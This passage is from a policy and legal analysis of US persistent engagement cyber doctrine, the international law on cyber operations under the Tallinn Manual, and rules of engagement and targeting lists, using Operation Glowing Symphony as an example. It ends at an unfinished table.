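In its vision paper, Cyber Command listed two risks: strain on its scarce forces, and accusations that the United States was militarizing cyberspace. It did not discuss escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett tried to address that omission with the idea of an "agreed battle", which they borrowed from Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who popularized the escalation ladder. Kahn thought that two sides in a limited conflict could come to recognize which moves were within the rules, even if they had never negotiated any.

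On this view, rivals have reached a similar "agreed competition" in cyberspace. Its upper limit is an effect equivalent to an armed attack, which would let the victim claim a right to use military force in self-defense. Below that limit, states compete by reaching more systems and using more third parties. They break the agreement if they cause physical damage.

Fischerkeller and Harknett expect constant contact to make these limits clearer, because each side learns from the other's reactions. They add that operators can reduce the danger by choosing effects that are reversible, noticeable only to the adversary's leaders, or adjustable during the operation. Later in 2018, Fischerkeller acknowledged in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* that the competition was still maturing and that states might disagree about which operations were acceptable.

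The historical record gives the theory some support. The two authors discuss three cases in which they believe hackers caused physical damage, including the Stuxnet malware attack on an Iranian nuclear plant and an attack on a German steel mill. None led to a spiral of retaliation. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* similarly finds that decades of operations between rivals have rarely caused serious escalation, partly because people were in charge and could pause or abort the operations. By 2022 the Hoover Institution's Jacquelyn Schneider thought that norms against escalation were taking hold, although her colleague Lin disagreed with much of her argument.

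However, all of Fischerkeller and Harknett's cases date from before 2018, when, according to the doctrine, the United States was holding back. They therefore cannot show what happens when both sides are active. A later essay in Lawfare also warns that stability may weaken as political crises multiply, so three decades of calm are a poor guide to the next decade.

The theory also has an internal tension. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that a state that keeps losing ground may see no option but to break the limits. They use this to argue that the United States should compete harder, but the same reasoning would apply to China or Russia if the United States were winning, and Cyber Command's stated aim is superiority. They partly concede this, since they see a case for restraint once a state has a lasting advantage. They also predict that rivals will at first react in ways meant to frighten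 Washington, and advise policymakers not to lose their resolve. This may be sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because supporters can dismiss early signs of escalation as bluff.

Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, writing in Lawfare, supported the idea of tacit bargaining but doubted that an agreed competition could be confined to cyberspace. Their doubt is reasonable because a government that loses an important network can respond with sanctions or missiles.

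Unwritten limits are also difficult to put into an approval. An official can write "no physical damage" in an order, but the other limits are mostly implied by how rivals have reacted before, and neither a human operator nor an AI agent can look them up.

### Has it worked?

According to Fischerkeller and Harknett's summary of the vision paper, Cyber Command expected persistent engagement to make many adversaries move resources to defense and attack less. Five years later, the Department of Defense reported that malicious cyber activity "continues to grow in both volume and severity". It might have grown faster without the doctrine, but no public evidence shows this. The department said it had carried out a "significant number" of operations, notably to protect US elections, but gave no measurable results.

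Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves wrote in 2021 that rivals' operations had become more frequent and sophisticated over the previous 15 years, and they blamed the government's continued reliance on deterrence. That is a reasonable explanation for most of the period, but by 2021 Cyber Command had been practicing persistent engagement for three years and the trend had not reversed.

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence for invited operations than for uninvited ones. The Department of Defense attributed the limited results of Russian cyberattacks largely to resilient Ukrainian networks and international support. Secret operations against Russian hackers may also have helped, but the department did not mention them in its public explanation.

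RUSI, a British defense think tank, recommends a narrower version of the approach, in which operations in foreign networks concentrate on collecting intelligence and on the infrastructure that adversaries use for hacking. An official could write these priorities into a campaign approval, which would then exclude the railway in the earlier example unless the purpose was to collect intelligence.

### The strategies of 2023 and 2026

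The Biden administration kept the doctrine. In its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense promised to continue defending forward and to use cyberspace operations for "campaigning", meaning efforts to frustrate adversaries below the level of armed conflict. The department was also more cautious than in 2018, admitting that cyber capabilities had little deterrent effect on their own and saying it would pay attention to how adversaries perceived its operations to avoid unintended escalation. Brooking and Lonergan (2023), in *Welcome to Cyber Realism*, noted the absence of bold new buzzwords. But "campaigning" mattered for approvals because the department was openly describing its peacetime cyber work as campaigns.

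The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, doesn't use the terms "persistent engagement" or "defend forward", but it keeps the idea of defeating adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". The White House extended that idea to criminal groups' infrastructure and offered private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. It also said it would not confine its responses to cyberspace, which makes an agreement limited to cyberspace even less plausible. The strategy promises to raise the costs of aggression, which is the language of deterrence that Fischerkeller and Harknett had criticized, and it omits the 2023 caution about escalation.

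The strategy does not itself give anyone new power to approve an operation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) described the posture as more aggressive but noted that the promised action plan was missing and that it was unclear whether the administration would ask for new authorities. In September, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that officials had previewed a new military strategy that emphasizes offensive operations and AI.

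That month Katherine Sutton, the Defense Department's top cyber official, said the department was receiving far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could fulfill (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The shortage of operators has probably restrained campaigns beyond what any approval requires, since a team can break into only so many networks at once. AI agents could remove much of that restraint. According to Just Security, many copies of a highly autonomous agent might work through an entire sector in parallel, unsupervised. If an official approves a campaign assuming that a few dozen people will carry it out, the same wording could authorize thousands of intrusions.

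## What does international law forbid or require?

International law forbids states from using force against each other or coercing each other on matters each may decide for itself. Both prohibitions apply to hacking. Governments disagree about whether the law also forbids simply breaking into a computer in another country. In an armed conflict, further rules protect civilians, but many apply only to "attacks", and governments disagree about which cyber operations are attacks. Several rules require someone to assess the facts while the operation is under way, regardless of what officials approved beforehand.

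### The Tallinn Manual

Very few treaties deal directly with cyber operations. Lawyers apply older ones, such as the United Nations Charter, and customary law, which forms when states follow a practice consistently because they believe the law requires it. Most state practice in cyberspace is secret, so custom is hard to establish.

Lawyers often start with Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a 2017 book of 154 rules with commentary. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research center in Tallinn, sponsored it, and Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, directed it. Two groups of experts tried to restate the law as it stood in June 2016, without improving it. They adopted a rule only when all of them accepted its wording, and they recorded their disagreements in the commentary. More than 50 states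 and international organizations sent delegations to comment on drafts, but no government adopted the result. The center's page on the book, CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, describes it as the view of its authors alone. Its rules bind a state only where they correctly describe customary law or a treaty that the state has joined.

CCDCOE launched a project in 2021 to produce a third edition of the Tallinn Manual, and invited experts around the world to propose changes in light of recent state practice. The University of Reading announced that Schmitt would direct it again, and Just Security's profile of his co-editor, *Marko Milanovic*, describes the project as ongoing. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (June 2025) reports new material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, probably for this edition. Lawyers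 were still debating the 2017 edition in 2026.

By the end of 2025, 36 governments had published their own national positions, according to *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026). These positions matter more than the manual because states, not experts, make international law. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, made this point in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020), the speech in which he also described NSPM-13. He said that projects like the manual "do not create new international law, which only states can make".

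### Breaking in without consent

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Most of the manual's experts thought that a remote operation causing physical damage would violate sovereignty, but they could not agree on which lesser intrusions would.

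In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied that sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach by itself. Britain treats it as a principle that explains other rules, such as the ban on intervention. France took nearly the opposite position in 2019, when its armed forces ministry said that a foreign state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means.

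Suppose a US team takes over a rented server in Lyon and uses it to reach a machine elsewhere, without disturbing anything the owner would notice. The British view is that this breaks no rule of international law, although the team has probably committed a crime under French law. Under the French view, the United States has probably violated France's sovereignty.

Ney took a position close to Britain's. He said there is not enough consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits operations that amount to neither force nor intervention, even when the host state has not consented. He noted that many states had stayed publicly silent about countless known intrusions. He also compared these operations to espionage, which the US does not consider a violation of international law in itself. Persistent engagement depends on this reasoning, since Cyber Command could hardly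 operate continuously in foreign networks if every entry were illegal.

Ney was more cautious than Wright. Department lawyers still take sovereignty into account, and Ney said only that not every infringement necessarily breaks the law, which leaves open the possibility that some do. He also acknowledged that an operation that does not resemble espionage may need closer scrutiny. This concession is important because copying files resembles espionage much more than wiping them does.

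States' silence about intrusions is not very strong evidence that the law permits them either. A government may not know about an intrusion, or it may keep quiet because it does the same thing. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, gives the example of Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee. The Obama administration called Russian meddling unacceptable but did not call it unlawful. Schmitt thinks the administration understood that a complaint about sovereignty would apply equally to American operations. If he is right, the silence shows that states want to keep their options open, not that they believe the law permits intrusion.

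Most NATO allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can violate, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a summary of a 2026 paper by two lawyers who have worked at CCDCOE. Most would probably find no violation when the effects are negligible, and would decide case by case when the harm is between negligible and substantial. Even governments that reject the British position might therefore consider it lawful to pass through a foreign server if the effects there are negligible. France takes a stricter view, so if a mandate allows operators to use servers in any allied country, the legal risk depends on the country.

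### Coercion and force

The ban on intervention (Rule 66) is less controversial but harder to violate, because an operation must coerce another state in a matter that state may decide for itself, such as its political or economic system. Governments usually give the example of hacking that prevents an election or changes the result. Britain would add operations that disrupt the basic work of Parliament or the stability of the financial system. Ney acknowledged that states do not agree on the exact scope of the rule, and said his department's lawyers "must tread carefully" even when only a few governments have publicly called a type of operation unlawful.

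Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The Tallinn experts agreed that a cyber operation causing injury or physical damage is a use of force. They also thought, by analogy with an International Court of Justice ruling, that giving a foreign armed group malware and training in its use could be a use of force, but that merely funding the group would not be.

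The Tallinn Manual 2.0 gives no clear test for whether other operations are uses of force, but its commentary to Rule 69 lists eight factors that governments are likely to consider. Severity is the most important. The others are immediacy (how soon the effects follow), directness (how closely cause and effect are linked), invasiveness (how far operators penetrate protected systems), how measurable the effects are, whether the operation has a military character, how deeply a state is involved, and presumptive legality (whether the operation resembles something that international law generally permits, such as propaganda or spying).

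The factors help predict how governments will react, but they do not produce a definite answer. A hack that blacks out a city for six hours is direct and invasive, and the victim can measure its effects. Its severity depends on what happens in the hospitals, which the operator may not know. Under the simpler test Ney described, lawyers consider whether the operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it. ComplexDiscovery reports that many NATO allies would also consider serious economic harm.

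The classification affects how the victim may respond. Most governments reserve the term "armed attack", which triggers the right of self-defense, for the gravest uses of force. The United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack, so by its reasoning, any American operation that amounts to such force would entitle the victim to use force in self-defense.

Consent and self-defense can excuse an act that international law would otherwise prohibit. Consent covers only what the host state has agreed to, and self-defense requires an actual or imminent armed attack. A state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make another state stop breaking the law. Schmitt explains that a state may take them only against the state responsible. Countermeasures therefore do not excuse breaking into a server in a third country that has done nothing wrong.

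A plea of necessity might excuse a cyber operation that would otherwise be unlawful. Few operations would qualify, because the state would have to face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, have no other way to protect it, and avoid putting another state in similar danger. Ney said that countermeasures are also often unavailable, because lawyers may be unable to establish in time that the hostile activity was illegal or that a particular state was responsible.

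### When is a cyber operation an attack?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies once an armed conflict exists. According to Ney, the Defense Department also follows the law's principles in other military operations, but as a matter of policy.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Biggio and Kastelic treat its basic rules on attacks as customary law that binds every state. An attack in this sense differs from the "armed attack" that permits self-defense and from the "cyberspace attack" of US doctrine, which includes any noticeable denial of function.

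Under Rule 92 of the manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The harm can be indirect. If operators shut down an electricity network and a hospital loses power, the foreseeable deaths of intensive care patients count, as CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* notes.

Governments disagree about whether an operation that stops a system from working without breaking it is an attack. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a six-hour power outage registers as "disruption" and a destroyed substation as "damage". The paper also lists, among the effects of recent cyber operations, the brief loss of power in Caracas as US forces entered Venezuela. If nobody was hurt and the power returned without repairs, some governments would say that the grid was not attacked.

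All the Tallinn experts accepted physical damage as the test, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), which reports on a conference about cyber conflict in Tallinn. Most also counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts. A minority would have counted other losses of function. Ukraine recently adopted the majority's position.

The published positions of three governments lead to different results in simple cases. Each government explicitly states some of its answers below, and the others follow from its general test.

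| Operation in an armed conflict | Israel | France | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files from a server | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Flooding a propaganda website with traffic until it goes offline | Not an attack | Not an attack | Probably an attack |
| Encrypting a server so that its owner has to rebuild it | Not an attack, without physical damage | Attack | Attack |
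| Cutting power to a military airfield when an aircraft is likely to crash | Probably an attack | Attack | Attack |

Israel defends the narrow reading partly on historical grounds. Lawyers have never treated economic sanctions, psychological warfare or some types of electronic warfare as attacks, although all can seriously disrupt an enemy, and Israel sees no new rule for cyberspace. It also prefers a technical test of physical damage because the result does not depend on how the victim chooses to handle the loss.

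Ireland replies that the narrow reading would let a state disable a civilian electricity, banking or communications network without following essential rules that protect civilians, which in its view would defeat the purpose of the Geneva Conventions. The argument is strong, since civilians without electricity need protection whether or not a transformer has burned out. But a broad reading needs a lower limit, or a few minutes of slow internet would be an attack. Under France's test, an operation with temporary effects is an attack if the adversary has to do something to restore the system, such as reinstalling a network. An investigator could apply this test afterwards, but the operator has to predict the result, which requires knowing how well the victim's backups work.

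Of the 24 governments that mention attacks in their national positions, Biggio and Kastelic classify six as taking the narrow view and 12 as taking the broad view. The other six take no clear position. This count depends on interpretation. For example, New Zealand includes a loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic think this means permanent loss and call the position narrow, while CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that do not require physical damage. The United States has not adopted a firm test. In 2016 it said that states should consider, among other things, whether the effects are kinetic and how extensive they are.

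An operation below the threshold of an attack still has some legal limits. Commanders must take care to spare civilians, and the US position is that forces may destroy enemy property only when the necessities of war imperatively demand it. It is less clear whether forces may deliberately disable a civilian system. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, even these operations must be directed only at military objectives, whereas Israel applies the targeting rules only to attacks. Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent, first saying that the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets covers all military operations, then leaving it out of a later worked example.

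### Is data an object?

The rented server that holds an ISIS editor's videos also holds the files of a hundred other customers. If operators erase everything on it, the hardware still works and the hosting company can rent it out the next day. Whether the operators have destroyed civilian objects depends on whether data counts as an object.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought data was not an "object". CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* explains that they took the word's ordinary meaning to be something material, visible and tangible. Supporters also stress what the treaty's drafters would have meant by it. On this view, the other customers' files do not count unless losing them has a physical effect or stops a system from working. Mačák's *Military Objectives 2.0* criticized this "emerging orthodoxy" and argued that lawyers should interpret the term progressively to include data. Schmitt (2015) replied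 to the critics.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues from consequences, warning of "an important protection gap" if the law does not cover essential civilian data, such as medical files, bank accounts, tax records and election lists. The argument is persuasive for those examples, but if all data is an object, deliberately deleting one civilian's holiday photographs would be an attack on a civilian object. The ICRC avoids this result by speaking of "essential" data, although the general treaty rule protects civilian objects whether or not they are essential.

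Only 11 governments have addressed whether data is an object. Biggio and Kastelic count seven that say it is, two that say it is not and two that want further study. The two sides are closer than this count suggests, because Denmark, which says data is not an object, accepts that deleting data can be an attack if it foreseeably leads to injury or physical damage. Both sides would therefore probably agree that erasing a hospital's medication records can be an attack, but they would disagree about pension records.

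Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with two data centers, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. An armed force releases malware against the power grid that supplies both. If the malware is likely to start fires, everyone agrees that the operation is an attack, but under the narrow view planners can consider only the risk to buildings and equipment and ignore the lost records. If the malware is likely to erase data without causing physical damage, under the narrow view the operation is not an attack. Under the broad view, the full set of rules applies in both cases. The attacker may have to erase the military data instead of destroying the building, if that would bring a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians.

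The Lieber Institute considers a broad revision of the treaties unrealistic for now. States will probably have to settle the question through national positions, legislation and military guidance. Until they do, two allies working on the same operation could count its civilian harm differently, and a mandate that refers only to "civilian objects" would not resolve the difference.

### Choosing the target and limiting the harm

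If an operation is an attack, Rule 99 prohibits directing it at civilian objects. Under Rule 100, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A server can therefore stop being a lawful target when its military customer moves to another company.

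Infrastructure that both civilians and armed forces use is a military objective under Rule 101, so the rented server might qualify because of a single customer. The attacker still has to consider the harm to the other customers. Under Rule 112, an attacker may not treat several separate military targets within mostly civilian infrastructure as one target when doing so would harm civilians. An operator who can erase two military accounts individually should not erase the whole data center.

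Rule 102 requires a careful assessment before anyone concludes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is serving the enemy's military. Rules 105 and 111 prohibit indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of malware that spreads uncontrollably and erases both civilian and military data.

Proportionality (Rule 113) prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The rule contains no number or formula for making that comparison. Planners have methods for estimating harm, but someone still has to decide whether, for example, leaving a town without online banking for two days is excessive when the gain is disabling one military network. The legality of that decision depends on what the person could reasonably expect at the time, so an attack that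 causes unexpected harm is not automatically illegal.

The manual then lists precautions. The broadest is constant care (Rule 114), which applies to all cyber operations during hostilities, including those that are not attacks. It would cover an operator who is only exploring a network but might crash a fragile hospital system by scanning it. Under Rule 115, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. Rule 116 requires them to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, for example by mapping the network first or building in a way to deactivate the malware. Rule 117 prohibits launching an attack if they expect excessive harm, and Rule 118 covers the choice between targets that offer a similar advantage.

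Rule 119 applies to people who carry out an attack as well as those who plan or approve it. They must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm will be excessive. Senior approval does not remove this duty, so an operator who finds patient records on a supposed military server has to stop even if the server is on an approved list. In practice, this is possible only if someone notices the records while the attack can still be stopped. If the malware acts within a second and nobody can recall it, nearly all the checking has to happen before release.

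Protected medical systems may become easier to recognize. The ICRC is leading work on a "digital emblem", the equivalent of a red cross painted on a hospital roof. According to the Lieber Institute, the CCDCOE tested a version in a 2025 exercise, and the project began moving toward practical use in 2026. Operators would need to be able to check for the emblem without revealing themselves, and medical units would need to be able to switch it off. It would cover only medical services entitled to display the physical emblem, so a missing emblem would not prove that a system was a lawful target.

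### Neutral countries and the route to the target

The law of neutrality protects countries that stay out of a war between other states. It probably did not govern the dispute over ISIS servers in allied countries, because the campaign against ISIS was not a war between states. It would matter greatly in a war with China or Russia, because many of the machines between an American operator and the target would be in neutral countries.

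Rules 150 and 151 prohibit a warring state from directing hostile cyber operations at neutral infrastructure or conducting them from neutral territory. But internet traffic crosses borders automatically, and neither the sender nor the neutral country controls its whole route. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land warfare provides two imperfect comparisons. A neutral country does not have to stop warring states from using its telegraph and telephone lines, but those states may not move troops or convoys of munitions across its territory.

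An ordinary command passing through a router in a neutral country is much like a telegram. Malware passing through on its way to a target could be like either a telegram or a shipment of weapons. The Defense Department's law of war manual leans toward treating it like a telegram, as long as it has no destructive effects in the neutral country.

Taking control of a neutral country's server is harder to defend than sending traffic through it. The Tallinn experts thought that Rule 151 covered taking remote control of neutral infrastructure and using it for hostile operations. PPD-20 made a similar distinction by exempting the "simple transit" of commands from its consent requirement. The important question about an intrusion path is therefore what operators do to each machine along it. Breaking into a single neutral server probably raises a legal problem, even though forwarding traffic through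 ten neutral routers may not.

Rule 152 also bars the neutral country from knowingly letting either side conduct hostile operations from its infrastructure. If it fails to end them, the injured side may take the steps necessary to counter them under Rule 153. Before relying on this exception, officials would have to find out what the neutral government knew and whether it had failed to act. An operator is unlikely to learn either from inside the server.

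### Judgments that cannot all be made in advance

Defense Department lawyers ask many of the relevant questions during review. According to Ney, they ask where the target is, what it is used for, how operators will gain access, and which people or services the effects may reach. Their answers hold only while the facts stay the same, and some rules are much more sensitive to a change in the facts than others.

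| Rule | What someone must judge | What officials can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty (4) | Which country hosts this machine, and what has it consented to? | The permitted countries, but not the location of an undiscovered machine |
| Use of force (68–69) | How serious will the effects be? | An upper limit on effects, if the forecast is reliable |
| Attack (92) | What harm is reasonably foreseeable? | Which legal reading to apply, and the likely result for known systems |
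| Military objectives and shared systems (99–102) | What is this system used for now, and what would disabling it achieve? | The status of named targets, until their use changes |
| Proportionality (113, 117) | Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | The answer for the conditions that planners examined |
| Constant care (114) | Does the next step endanger civilians? | Which precautions to take, but not every danger |
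| Verification (115) | Is this the system that planners had in mind, and is it still military? | The evidence that operators must obtain |
| Cancelling or suspending (119) | Has a new fact undermined the approval? | Some stop conditions, but not every fact that should trigger one |
| Neutrality (150–153) | Is the machine in a neutral country, and are operators taking control of it? | A ban on breaking into neutral systems |

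Officials can reduce the number of judgments an operator must make by setting rules stricter than the law. They might forbid any entry into neutral systems, even where an exception could apply, or treat every loss of function as an attack. Under the second rule, an operator would no longer have to choose between the French and Israeli positions. Stricter rules would also rule out some lawful operations.

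This approach works less well for proportionality, which requires comparing unlike things. A cap on the number of affected civilian machines, though easy to write, could miss serious harm, because one of those machines might control a ventilator. Proportionality also depends on the current military advantage, and a target that mattered greatly on the morning of an offensive may matter little a week later.

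Switzerland's published position is that a responsible actor should generally be able to assess the potential impact of its actions. That is reasonable to expect when analysts have studied a named target for months, but much harder to meet when the operator discovered the machine a minute ago and may not even know its owner or country.

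## How do rules of engagement and target lists set the limits of a mission?

Rules of engagement (ROE) define which actions a military unit may take and when it needs permission. Target lists specify the people, systems and facilities it may act against. Commanders must keep both within the law, and often make them stricter than the law requires. In cyber operations, both work best for targets that planners have studied for a long time. They are less useful for the machines operators go through to reach a target, and a list can go out of date as soon as the adversary rents a new server. The declassified records of Operation Glowing Symphony, though heavily censored, show how the US military handled these problems in 2016.

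### Self-defense and mission rules

The US military has Standing Rules of Engagement, which apply even when a unit has no particular mission. The general part of the public version, from 2005, is unclassified, but the part on information operations, which then included hacking, is secret. The rules separate self-defense from "mission accomplishment". A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. To use force for any other purpose, the unit needs a mission and rules for that mission.

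The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) makes much the same distinction. Serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote it because real ROE are nearly always secret, which makes it hard for officers from different countries to train together. It offers sample rules that any country can adapt. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2022) has a similar purpose.

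Self-defense is hard to apply to computer networks. A ship's crew can see another vessel turn toward them and aim its weapons, but a probe of a military network might be preparation for an attack, intelligence collection or part of a random scan of the whole internet. Cole and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest considering the operation's severity, immediacy, directness and effects.

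According to DefenseScoop's sources, US presidential policies have also, over time, narrowed commanders' standing permission to respond with offensive cyber measures, except in certain defined circumstances. Gary Corn told the outlet that the old principle of shooting back when shot at is "murkier in cyber". Offensive cyber operations therefore usually depend on mission-specific rules.

The military took years to write such rules. In 2011 General Keith Alexander, then head of Cyber Command, said that officials were still working on standing rules for cyberspace, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. Nextgov's *What does international law mean for cyber warfare?* (2013) reported that the rules were still unfinished and would be classified once complete.

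In *Rules of Engagement for Cyberspace Operations*, Kehler, Lin and Sulmeyer (2017) identify command and control and the escalation of force as particular difficulties. A soldier at a checkpoint can shout, then fire a warning shot, and only then shoot at a driver who refuses to stop. Gradual escalation is much harder in cyber operations because a hacker who warns the target will probably lose access to the network.

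### Permissions with blanks to fill in

Rules of engagement differ in how they treat actions they do not mention. The Sanremo handbook, by Cole and colleagues, takes a restrictive approach, under which commanders must assume that they may not take such actions except in self-defense. The US standing rules are permissive. They allow a commander to use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission, unless a specific measure restricts it or it needs approval from a more senior official.

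The gap between restrictive and permissive rules is smaller in practice for cyber operations, since most offensive ones need senior approval anyway. But an approved mission may still involve methods nobody thought to mention, such as entering a network through a contractor's building controls. Restrictive rules would forbid this until someone approved it, while permissive rules would allow it if the law and the rest of the mandate did. The choice of default would matter even more for an AI agent, which may come up with many methods its planners never considered.

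The handbook's first cyber rule bans all computer network attacks and is meant for missions that do not need them. The main alternative permits attacks when a named authority approves, and leaves blanks for the effect, the type of system and the state or group it belongs to. For a campaign against ISIS media, the completed rule might let Cyber Command deny ISIS the use of its media servers and accounts when the defense secretary approves. Another rule lets a unit explore a named target's systems without attacking them, also with a named authority's approval.

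This rule has no blank for specifying the route. The handbook has separate rules on crossing borders and on neutral states, and it requires a rule on neutrals in any armed conflict. But for cyberspace, it recommends only the rules on computer networks and satellites, and it describes cyberspace as "beyond the jurisdiction of any single nation". Few governments would accept that description now, because every server is in some country. A careful drafter could adapt a border rule to forbid operators from entering systems outside a list of countries.

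### Asking for more authority

A senior commander can issue a rule but keep control over its use. In the handbook's sample orders for enforcing a naval embargo, for example, crews may fire warning shots, but only the operation's commander can approve shots meant to disable a ship. Lower commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. A commander who finds the rules unclear or insufficient must ask for clarification or a change.

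A request has to explain why the unit needs a new rule and what will happen without it. In the handbook's example, warships from the fictional country Bravo harass the force enforcing the embargo, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial sea. The commander asks for permission to use force against the interference and to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. Headquarters approves the use of force but keeps the ships out of Bravo's waters because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy.

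A cyber team that reaches a server outside its permitted countries has the same problem, but waiting for an answer is riskier for the team than for a ship outside a territorial sea. This is one reason commanders want broad authority at the start. Headquarters could also settle in advance how to handle some likely requests, for example by naming the officer who can add a country at night.

Rules of engagement (ROE) change during a mission. Under the handbook's system, every ROE message repeats all the rules in force, so a commander needs only the latest one.

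### How a target gets onto the list

ROE describe what a unit may do, but they do not usually identify individual targets. The military identifies those through the joint targeting cycle, which the Defense Department describes in its manual JP 3-60. Records obtained by the National Security Archive (2019) confirm that Cyber Command used the cycle for its own operations.

Suppose a commander wants to stop ISIS from distributing videos. Analysts look for the systems that matter most and propose a server as a target. They then develop the target, which means collecting evidence of what the server does, who uses it and how it connects to other systems. Intelligence agencies vet the target by checking whether this evidence is accurate. Targeting staff, with legal advice, decide whether the server is a valid target under the law of armed conflict and the ROE, and whether acting against it would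 serve the commander's aims. If the server passes these checks, it goes onto a target list, and planners compete with other units for priority. They also choose a method and estimate its collateral effects before a commander approves the action.

Units outside Cyber Command can ask its operators for help. A planning guide from the U.S. Army War College includes a standard form for this, the Cyber Effects Request Format.

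Staff also check the target against two other lists. A no-strike list contains objects, such as hospitals, that forces must not attack, usually because the law protects them. A restricted target list contains valid targets that forces may act against only under certain conditions. A revision of *Joint Publication 3-09*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on fire support, separated its discussion of the two lists to make the importance of each clearer. Cole and colleagues' checklist is stricter and bars attacks on anything on either list.

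The US distinction between restricted and no-strike lists is useful in cyberspace. If an intelligence agency is reading messages on an ISIS server, officials could put the server on the restricted list. Operators could then explore it but would need the agency's agreement to shut it down. A no-strike entry for a hospital's network should probably rule out even scanning it. But many no-strike lists are organized around physical places, and an operator who finds an unfamiliar network address may not know that it belongs to a hospital.

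Before approving an operation, officials also compare its military benefit with the intelligence they would lose. They can no longer see who is using a server once it goes offline, and an attack may expose the tool or access that made it possible. People often disagree about this tradeoff because one agency gains the military benefit and another loses the intelligence. *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* (Vavra, 2020) reports that Ash Carter, the defense secretary during Glowing Symphony, later complained that when Cyber Command did produce something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use. Carter also faulted the command itself, saying it "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against ISIS.

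A related check, deconfliction, is meant to stop friendly operations from interfering with each other. Two agencies may be inside the same server without knowing it, and one could expose the other by changing a password.

In a presentation from around the time of Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command staff called the targeting cycle "optimized for lethal effects" and therefore less suitable for nonlethal or temporary ones, according to the National Security Archive. They recommended it only for operations comparable to conventional fires, such as artillery or air strikes. Their criticism makes sense because an adversary can replace a lost server much faster than a destroyed bridge.

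### Addresses, accounts and machines

A cyber target is hard to define. US joint doctrine describes cyberspace in three layers: physical equipment, the logical network of addresses and software, and the online identities that people use. An entry on a target list can refer to any of these layers, and each can change while the others stay the same.

A network address is easy to write down, but an internet provider may give it to another customer next week. Many websites can also share one address, so operators who block it to take an ISIS site offline may also block a bakery's site.

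Even an account, which seems more closely tied to a person, may be one of dozens that person has, or several people may share it. A login does not prove who is at the keyboard either, because passwords can be stolen, as they were in Glowing Symphony.

A physical machine's serial number is more stable. But cloud companies run many customers' virtual servers on one machine and can move a virtual server to other hardware, sometimes in another country. The machine on the list would then no longer be the right target, because the ISIS videos would be available from somewhere else.

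The US military sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organizations. Around the time of Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's staff mentioned discussions about adding "networks", but the National Security Archive does not know the outcome. A category for networks would suit groups like ISIS, whose networks survive the loss of a single server. It would also leave more to the operator's judgment, because the operator would have to decide whether each new machine belonged to the targeted network.

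The planners of Glowing Symphony partly avoided the problem by listing each person with all their known accounts and addresses. If one address had changed, operators could compare the other details before acting. The list still could not include an account that an editor created the next morning. Officials could approve "any account this editor uses", but then someone would have to establish that a new account was his.

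### What officials approved in Glowing Symphony

Cyber Command set up Joint Task Force ARES in May 2016 to damage and destroy ISIS networks, computers and phones. Its founding orders required it to coordinate with other forces and intelligence agencies, but put no geographic limits on where it could pursue ISIS systems, according to the National Security Archive. Authorizing an operation took another six months, and a series of documents shows some of the steps.

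| Date | Document | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
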